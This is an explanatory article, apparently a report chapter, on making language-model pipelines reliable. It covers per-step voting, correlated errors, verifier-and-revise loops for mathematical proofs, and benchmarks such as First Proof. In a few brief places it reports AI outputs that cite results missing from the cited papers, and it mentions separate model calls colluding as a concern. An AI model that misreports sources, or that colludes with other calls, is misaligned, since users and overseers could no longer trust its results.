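Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains *a* wrong votes, it contains *a* + *k* right ones, and its probability is *p*^(*a*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*a*. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability *p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^(*a*+*k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *a* is. Since all possible races pair off like this, those are also the overall odds that the right answer wins, and

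chance that a move is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

A task with *s* steps succeeds only if every step is right, so

chance of completing the task = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

With *p* = 0.999 and the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first reply) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero (about 10^−456) |
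| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer. By the same calculation, a much weaker model that got one reply in ten wrong would have a 98% chance of finishing the puzzle with a required lead of eight votes.

### What the votes cost

On average, each vote adds 2*p* − 1 to the right answer's lead, so reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes per move. That is just over three votes at *p* = 0.999 with a required lead of three, and ten votes at *p* = 0.9 with a required lead of eight.

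Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. At *p* = 0.999, a task a thousand times as long needs one more vote of lead for the same chance of success, and a billion-step task would need a lead of four. The required lead *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total number of votes grows as *s* ln *s*.

This holds only if each call covers a single step. If a call covers *m* steps, two replies count as votes for the same answer only when all *m* steps match, and the chance that a reply gets every step right falls to *p*^*m*. As *m* grows, most votes are wasted. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost for a given *k* rises by a factor of 1/*p*^(*m*−1). At *p* = 0.999, calls of 100 steps would add about 10% to the cost, calls of 1,000 steps would nearly triple it, and calls of 10,000 steps would multiply it by about 22,000.

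The formula assumes that *p* stays constant however many steps a model has already taken. On that assumption, calls of a hundred steps would be affordable.

### Errors that breed errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct through 15 turns.

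The growing length of the input explains part of the decline. To isolate the rest, the researchers rewrote the transcript so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the transcript contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

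Larger models still had the problem. Very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the transcript had no errors, but their accuracy dropped when it did. Prompting models to check their own answers helped only partly. Removing earlier turns from the input helped, and MAKER does this at every move. A wrong reply that loses the vote never appears in a later call's input.

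Sinha and colleagues also found that self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. So fresh calls help most with models without this training, such as gpt-4.1-mini. When the researchers put many words into a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy. Majority voting on these long turns brought only marginal gains, as expected when each vote covers many steps.

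### A million moves and one bad one

Meyerson and colleagues used their formulas to choose a model before paying for the full run. They tested each candidate on a random sample of moves, estimated *p*, and calculated how much a 95% chance of success would cost. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token and the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest total cost. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the team rejected it because its hosting service was less dependable, which matters over millions of calls. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they made no errors, because the puzzle needs more than a million calls.

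In the main run, three rounds of votes settled the vast majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. One peg held only disk 13, and another held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the two published wrong replies, the model read the stack from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. One reply listed disk 13 at the bottom of the new stack and the other at the top, so the harness counted them as different answers, which probably helped the right answer pull ahead. A simple check for illegal moves would have rejected both, but MAKER's format check tested only whether all the disks were present.

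If errors had been independent and equally likely at every move, the first two replies would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher, especially when the harness repaired malformed replies instead of discarding them. Red-flagging barely changed the average error rate, since long replies were rare, but it removed many of these double errors. The team had missed the problem in a preliminary test. When gpt-4.1-mini ran twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times, but a sample that small is unlikely to include any of a handful of bad moves out of a million.

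The researchers have started to relax the requirement that a person break the task into steps. In a second experiment, gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and further calls to the model voted on the proposals and on the combined results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of pairs of six-digit numbers. Arithmetic problems can be split in an obvious way, though, and the researchers leave open which important tasks can be split at all.

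Meyerson and colleagues also expect safety benefits, which the puzzle experiment did not test. In their view, a small model that receives only one tiny step is easier to restrict and audit than a powerful model in charge of the whole task, and separate calls have fewer opportunities to collude.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at Caltech on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures appeared in print in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His machines were circuits of simple logic gates, and every component had some constant probability of failure (Gács, 1986). Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on many lines and correct the faulty lines by majority vote. With enough redundancy, the chance of a wrong result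 can be made to approach zero, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018) explain in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*.

Von Neumann's problem was harder than MAKER's in one respect, because the gates that took the majority could fail too, while MAKER counts its votes with ordinary code, which practically never miscounts. But von Neumann's basic calculation assumed that components fail independently. That is a reasonable starting point for physical parts, where random noise in one has little to do with noise in the next. The assumption is riskier for repeated calls to the same model, as Fowler warned in 2023.

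Newer theory has not removed the assumption. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes to groups of agents that check parts of each other's work. Its theorems cover failures that leave a visible gap, such as an agent that abstains or a test that times out, but not confidently wrong messages or correlated failures. Red-flagging turns some of these excluded errors into visible gaps by discarding the reply, which the harness can then replace with another call.

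### When more votes confirm the error

Nearly all moves in the Towers of Hanoi are about equally easy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, where the difficulty varies more from move to move. The board is a row of 2*n* + 1 squares, with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The two colors have to trade places. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other color to reach it. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 255 for *n* = 15. At MAKER's error rates, voting would solve a puzzle of that length easily.

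As in MAKER, the prompt contained a winning strategy, and each call had to output one move and the new board. The models got most steps right nearly every time, but on a few steps o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once *n* reached 12, and so was GPT-5.2 at *n* = 15. o4-mini's errors usually came from writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. It typically left one checker out of a long row of the same color, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

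The voting formula also works for *p* below one half, but there a larger required lead makes the right answer less likely to win. If a call is right 40% of the time, a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and a lead of ten less than 2% of the time. A single move with *p* below one half is enough to ruin the whole solution, because the harness never returns to a move it has accepted.

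Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, makes extra model calls only when replies differ. The harness first makes several independent calls (usually *n*) for the next move and accepts the answer if they all match. If they don't, it makes calls that each predict the next eight moves, some starting from the current board and others from the board one move earlier. If a reply that starts earlier doesn't first reproduce the move the harness has already accepted, the harness discards it and samples again. Each remaining reply counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

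The earlier start helps because a move that is hard at the beginning of a reply can be easy in the middle of one. GPT-5.2 predicted its hardest move at *n* = 15 correctly 50% of the time when the reply began with that move, 74% when it began one move earlier and 100% when it began two moves earlier. In the replies that began one move earlier, the first move was also right 74% of the time. This suggests that the replies that failed on the hard move had mostly gone wrong on the move before it, which the harness already had and could check.

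The results show the percentage of puzzles solved in 50 runs per setting. "Voting" means accepting the first answer to lead by three votes, as in MAKER, but without red-flagging.

| Model | *n* | Moves | One call per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
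| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle at *n* = 14 and almost every one at *n* = 16, but none at *n* = 15. One or two bad moves, rather than the length of the task, can explain this failure. A developer who had tested the system only at *n* = 14 and *n* = 16 would have had no warning of it. LEAD solved every puzzle at *n* = 15, but plain voting beat it with the Qwen model at *n* = 14.

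Success depended mostly on combining votes from different starting points. When the researchers removed that feature, o4-mini's success rate at *n* = 13 dropped from 76% to zero. When they kept it but shortened the predictions to the minimum, the rate was 28%.

LEAD uses far more tokens than voting, and it can miss a hard move if the first calls all agree on a wrong answer. At *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 used about 1.4 million tokens per puzzle with voting and 7.8 million with LEAD. At *n* = 17, false agreement became so common that the researchers raised the number of first votes to 70, and the total reached 43.5 million tokens.

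Many of these errors would have been easier to fix with ordinary code, such as a harness that takes only the move from the model and updates the board itself. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out tools because they wanted to study what models can do without them, and they suggest that numbering the checkers might also help. Their results matter most for steps that code can't take over. The results also complicate the case for giving every step its own call. On larger boards, GPT-5.2 did better when it made as many moves as it could before restarting than when it made one move per call, apparently because hard moves often fell in the middle of the longer replies.

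### Mistakes that different models share

The hard moves in Checkers Jumping varied a lot between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a mixture of models might get past them. In other settings, models share more of their mistakes.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. Their statistical model splits each judgment into a component shared by all voters and a component specific to one voter. The correlation *ρ* ranges from 0, when nothing is shared, to 1, when everything is. For repeated samples from the same model, the median *ρ* was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples gained almost nothing. For open-weight models from different families, *ρ* averaged about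 0.6.

If *ρ* is above zero, extra votes cannot push the error rate below a certain floor. For voters who are each right with probability *p* > 0.5, majority voting with an unlimited number of them still errs at the rate

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If each voter is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and stays there. As an illustration, the same *ρ* in the Towers of Hanoi, with *p* = 0.999, would leave about one error in 30,000 moves. That would mean about 35 wrong moves in the full puzzle, however large a lead the harness required. MAKER's errors must have been much closer to independent than that.

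In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a larger scale. One of their data sets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the best models may fail to catch each other's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

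Voting can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

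Forecasts show a similar pattern. Across 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using a score for how often both models give the same wrong answer. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. A developer who plans to use several models as voters would benefit from first measuring their shared errors on the actual task.

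Voting also needs answers that a harness can compare. A Towers of Hanoi move has exactly one correct form, but two correct programs may share hardly any lines, so a harness that looks for exact matches will split the vote between them. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives this as a reason voting over five samples added only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems. On a test of calls to software functions, voting added half a point.

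### Splitting up a tax decision

Office work rarely divides into a million equal steps. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested decomposition on an office task, working out the value-added tax on a sale between countries. Each case takes five decisions: what kind of goods or services are being sold, which country's tax applies, at what rate, whether an exemption applies, and whether the customer has to account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same and varied only how many workers shared the five decisions. Each worker was a model with its own instructions and its own view of the case. Ordinary code passed the results from one worker to the next, and there was no voting.

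One worker got 72% of the cases right, two workers 83%, three workers 83% and five workers 77%. A single agent without the coordinating code got 75.5%. These differences are too uncertain to show which number of workers is best. The study had only 40 synthetic cases, each run five times, and none of its main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A single agent with a longer prompt got 76.5% using nearly as many tokens as the two-worker version, and the gap between those two could also be due to chance.

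Splitting the work more finely changed where runs first went wrong. With one worker, 23 of 56 failed runs first went wrong on the choice of country. With five, only 6 of 46 did, but 39 first went wrong at the last decision, where a worker had to reconcile the other workers' results. Narrow steps made some decisions easier but left the difficulty of combining them to the end. The Towers of Hanoi doesn't have this difficulty, because the next call needs only the position of the disks.

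Santos also introduced faults into some runs. Timeouts and a brief failure of the rate table did little harm, because the harness detected them and retried. In another set of runs, Santos replaced one worker's result with a false record in the correct format that included a plausible but wrong legal citation. Accuracy fell in every version, most of all in those that split the work most finely. The false record could pass the format checks, and then the harness did not retry and later workers built on the error.

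## Competition proofs written by one call and checked by another

Voting doesn't help much with mathematical proofs because correct proofs, like correct programs, rarely match word for word. A harness can instead pass a proof to a second model call that looks for mistakes, and then ask for a repair. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried this on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Contestants get six problems over two days and must write full proofs. The organizers screen out problems that resemble known ones, so a model can't rely much on memorized solutions.

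### A draft, a bug report and five passes

All the calls go to the same model, without web search, code or other tools. The first call receives the problem and instructions that put rigor ahead of the final answer. A correct answer with faulty reasoning counts as a failure, and a model that can't find a full proof should present only the partial results it can prove. Most of these first drafts were poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always used them all. The second call prompts the model to review and improve the draft, which gives it more tokens to continue the work.

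The third call is the verifier. Its prompt tells it to grade the proof as an Olympiad grader would and not to try to fix it. It writes a bug report that sorts problems into two kinds. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, such as subtracting one inequality from another and assuming that the result still holds. The verifier skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks the rest. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks enough support. The verifier assumes the step is true and keeps reading, so one report can cover the whole proof.

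In an optional fourth step, a model call reviews the bug report and deletes unfounded complaints. In the fifth step, the model revises the proof. If it rejects a complaint, it can rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The new version goes back to the verifier, and the cycle repeats. The harness accepts a proof only after it has passed the verifier five times, and stops if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up. Since a run can end without a proof, Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times.

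### Five problems out of six

The loop solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models. Huang and Yang compared this with results from MathArena, which tests models on new math contests. MathArena had sampled 32 solutions to each problem, let the model choose the most promising, and given that one to human graders.

| Model | Best of 32 samples | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
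| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

(Huang and Yang give their own result as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.)

The comparison is imperfect because Huang and Yang write only that they ran the procedure "some number of times," so the loop may have used far more computing than the baseline's 32 samples. MathArena's graders scored the baseline, whereas the evidence for the five solutions is the proofs themselves, which Huang and Yang published in full. In the earliest runs, Gemini was also given hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. It later solved both without hints, using more computing.

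An independent test is more convincing. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code was released. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

All three models failed on the Olympiad's sixth problem, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. Gemini found a tiling with 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove that no smaller number would work. The proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile several rows tall can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. The true minimum is 2,112, so the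 proof could not have been repaired.

### Corrections that made answers worse

The loop's success was surprising because self-criticism had a mixed record. *Self-Refine* (2023) introduced a cycle in which one model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for example to make a chat reply more engaging or a program faster. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent wrote a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt, and the note was added to the input for the next attempt. The paper reported gains of 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks, 20% on questions that require combining several facts, and up to 11% on Python programming.

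In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its own answer doesn't give the right one the first time. They traced many of the gains from self-correction to the way researchers had run the tests. On reasoning questions, *Reflexion* and a similar method had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model had the right answer, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would score higher under that rule.

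Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with the answer key and then without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school math problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with answer key | Corrected, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
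| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the math problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The wrong options on the common-sense test often sounded relevant, and asking the model to look for problems could be enough to push it toward one of them.

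*Self-Refine* had a different flaw. On a task that required writing text around a list of concepts, the requirements were clearer in its feedback prompt than in its first prompt. With these prompts, self-correction raised scores from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Some later work has adopted their stricter protocol, including *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which uses only generic feedback prompts for this reason.

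### When checking is easier than writing

The Olympiad loop had no answer key either, and the same model wrote and checked the proofs. One difference is that GPT-3.5 had to decide whether its answer was right, which it did badly, while the Olympiad verifier had to quote a particular step and explain why it failed. This better feedback gave the next call a specific step to fix.

How much a separate check helps also depends on the task. Finding a proof can take many false starts, but a reader can check a finished one step by step without knowing how the writer found it. Checking the answer to a common-sense question is no easier than answering it, because both take the same knowledge.

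Huang and colleagues suggested that a good prompt already gets a model's best response, and that asking for corrections only distracts from it. That explanation fits short questions better than Olympiad problems, on which Gemini ran out of tokens before finishing. Some of the loop's gain may therefore come from having more tokens to work with. The 2025 models were also much better at mathematics than GPT-3.5.

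Huang and Yang did not measure how much each of these factors contributed, or how often their verifier was wrong. After months of use, they judged that it seldom missed a critical error and that running it again would usually catch one it had missed. It more often flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind.

### The ceiling set by the verifier

The verifier's error rates limit how reliable such a loop can be. Suppose that 20% of drafts are right, and that the verifier accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 69% of the 260 accepted drafts are right.

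In general, if drafts are right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right and wrong drafts with probabilities *a* and *b*,

chance that an accepted draft is right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table shows the result for *a* = 0.9.

| Share of drafts that are right (*p*) | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
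| 2% | 16% | 65% | 95% |

Sampling more drafts makes the user more likely to get an answer but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right, because the number of drafts does not appear in the formula. In the example, the verifier accepts 26% of all drafts, so the harness has a 95% chance of accepting at least one draft out of ten. An accepted draft has a 31% chance of being wrong, no matter how many drafts came before it. The table also shows why a verifier that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. When only 2% of drafts are right, the few wrong drafts that pass the verifier can easily outnumber the right ones.

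The harness requires five passes because repeated checks can lower *b*. If the five checks erred independently, one wrong draft in 100,000 would pass all of them, and more than 99.9% of accepted proofs would be correct. The harness would also reject 41% of correct drafts, although Huang and Yang's loop sends those back for revision instead of discarding them.

If the verifier's errors are fully correlated, however, *b* stays at 10%, while a correct draft still has five chances to be rejected by mistake. Only 60% of accepted drafts are then correct, compared with 69% after a single check. Huang and Yang found that repeated runs catch missed errors, which suggests that their verifier's errors were not fully correlated, but they give no numbers.

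### The cost of trying again

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how well it works to sample drafts until one passes when the verifier is a set of software tests with gaps. They had models write short Python programs, kept those that passed the usual tests, and ran them through a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the usual tests because they contained only whole numbers.

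The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For several models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, because GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than those models' programs that had passed the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, it was best to make no more than five attempts, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make none.

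The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula, which applies to a single task with a fixed *p*. Across many tasks, later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The size of the effect varied a lot between models, and the experiments covered only short programs.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the earlier result. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the verifier accepts 90% of right drafts from either model, 10% of the weak model's wrong drafts and 30% of the strong model's. An accepted draft is then right 69% of the time if it came from the weak model and 92% if it came from the strong one, even though the strong model's errors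 are harder to catch. The paper recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model that writes the drafts changes. It also warns that adding more model judges can increase the acceptance of wrong answers if the judges share blind spots.

### Aletheia on open problems

Google DeepMind has extended the method from contests to research with Aletheia, an agent introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). It is built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini for hard reasoning problems. A generator writes a solution and a verifier checks it. A solution judged correct goes to the user, one with minor flaws goes to a reviser, and a critically flawed one sends the generator back to the start. Aletheia can also search the web for published results and report that it has found no solution. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery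 with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that Aletheia scored about 46% on an internal set of PhD-level exercises, compared with about 38% at best for Deep Think alone.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports the failures along with the successes, which is rare in this field.

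| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers its verifier accepted | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

68.5% of the gradable answers were fundamentally wrong even though they had passed the verifier. Of the 13 useful ones, eight already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed new, but the team's experts thought none would merit a research paper.

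Aletheia returned wrong answers to 137 problems and no accepted answer to 488. Leaving aside the 12 ambiguous cases, it therefore gave a wrong answer to 22% of the problems it failed to solve. The verifier's error rate on any single draft may have been much lower, because a loop that keeps generating drafts gives it many chances to accept a wrong one. If a verifier accepts only one wrong draft in 20, it has a 23% chance of accepting at least one of five wrong drafts.

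Aletheia did better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two versions of the agent with different base models (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). A final model call graded each proof as correct, wrong or fixable, and rewrote the fixable ones. Both versions returned proofs for the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Outside and in-house experts judged four of the first version's six proofs correct and five of the second's, though two of the seven experts consulted on one of those found it incomplete.

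The team got its headline result of six out of six by using its own expertise to pick the better proof for each problem. A user with only one version and no expert would have received one or two bad proofs among the six. That is still far better than the December result, but the problems, the base models and the harness had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the loop alone.

One of the bad proofs, for the seventh problem, used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing the conditions the rule requires. The final call marked the proof as fixable and revised it, but the error remained. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, another company's model, also had trouble with the proof. It tended to object to other parts, and few published counterexamples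 could have helped it find the real error. To test whether it could find the flaw, the researchers had to cut the second half of the proof and spell out a convention that specialists take for granted.

### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker such as Lean or Coq removes this kind of error. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker, an ordinary program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. This makes *b* practically zero for errors of inference, so an accepted proof is right even if the model rarely succeeds. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their ceiling for this reason. A rejected draft wastes only computing time, so the harness can keep trying.

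The checker's feedback is also exact. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that proved 4,257 lemmas in about 16 days. The lemmas came from Iris, a framework for proving programs correct. One model call writes a proof and submits it to the proof checker Coq. If Coq rejects it, another call receives the error message and whatever remains to be proved, and tries again until the proof passes or the attempts run out. Nobody inspected a proof or restarted the run. The loop is much the same as Huang and Yang's, except that Coq doesn't need five passes to verify a proof.

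Lean cannot check whether a theorem has been stated as intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone omits "positive" when entering it, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept the disproof. Similarly, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers did not solve the intended problem. Sometimes the database had left out a condition, but more often Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in a valid but unintended sense. In one case, the error was in Erdős's own wording, which the database had copied accurately.

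Another drawback of formal proofs is that only a tiny share of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits the results a proof can build on, as Feng and colleagues note in their study of the Erdős problems. Formal proofs are also hard to read. After the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728, a mathematician had to translate it into ordinary prose, with a lot of help from ChatGPT, in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

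Researchers use formal proofs despite these limits. In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved long-standing open problems with computer-checked proofs. Aarhus University, where one of the system's developers works, notes that the strongest systems, both formal and informal, are typically harnesses around general models. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released ten results on open problems in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. The company also released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

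### Which loops outsiders can rebuild

Huang and Yang published their code, their solver and verifier prompts, and the order of the steps, so MathArena could test the loop independently. The description of Aria also explains which call does what and when the system stops. For Aletheia, Google DeepMind has published a flow chart, the final checking prompt, and the raw prompts and outputs. Readers can use these to follow the design and judge the results, but they could not reproduce the agent from the flow chart alone.

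Less is public about the systems that Google and OpenAI used to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Google's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes only in outline its use of parallel lines of reasoning, extra training, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Reviewers judged that about five of OpenAI's ten solutions to the first set of First Proof problems were correct. According to InfoQ (2026), people had helped pick the best outputs from several attempts, so humans did part of the checking.

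The organizers of First Proof tightened the rules for a second set of ten problems in June 2026. They ran every system themselves, required the teams to publish their harness code, and had two or three specialists review each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the decisions and the costs.

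| System | Main model | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil solved two problems that the single prompt did not, and its proof for one of them used a new approach that impressed the referees. It also failed a problem because of a server error, which Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have solved otherwise. The UCLA harness solved the same five problems as the single prompt but cost 41 times as much. Timeouts corrupted Momus's run. Each system ran only once, so a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck, and ProofCouncil's lead may also come partly from its use of other models. The gains are much smaller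 than those at the 2025 Olympiad, perhaps because GPT-5.5 Pro already does more of the drafting and checking within a single call.

Some of the harnesses' failures were easier to recognize than the single prompt's. On the fourth problem, the single prompt produced a proof that cited a theorem almost identical to the one to be proved, from a paper that doesn't contain it, while ProofCouncil's attempt made clear that it was only a partial solution. But on the third problem, the UCLA harness and the single prompt both relied on a similar pair of lemmas, attributed to papers where the referees could not find them, and the harness submitted its proof anyway.

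## A simulated and a real shop run from external notes

Running a shop takes hundreds of small decisions that depend on earlier events, such as what to order today given what arrived last week. Unlike a proof, it never yields a finished product that a referee can check line by line. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long agents could keep a simulated vending machine business going when most of its history no longer fit in the context window. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. Most runs in their test use about 25 million tokens.

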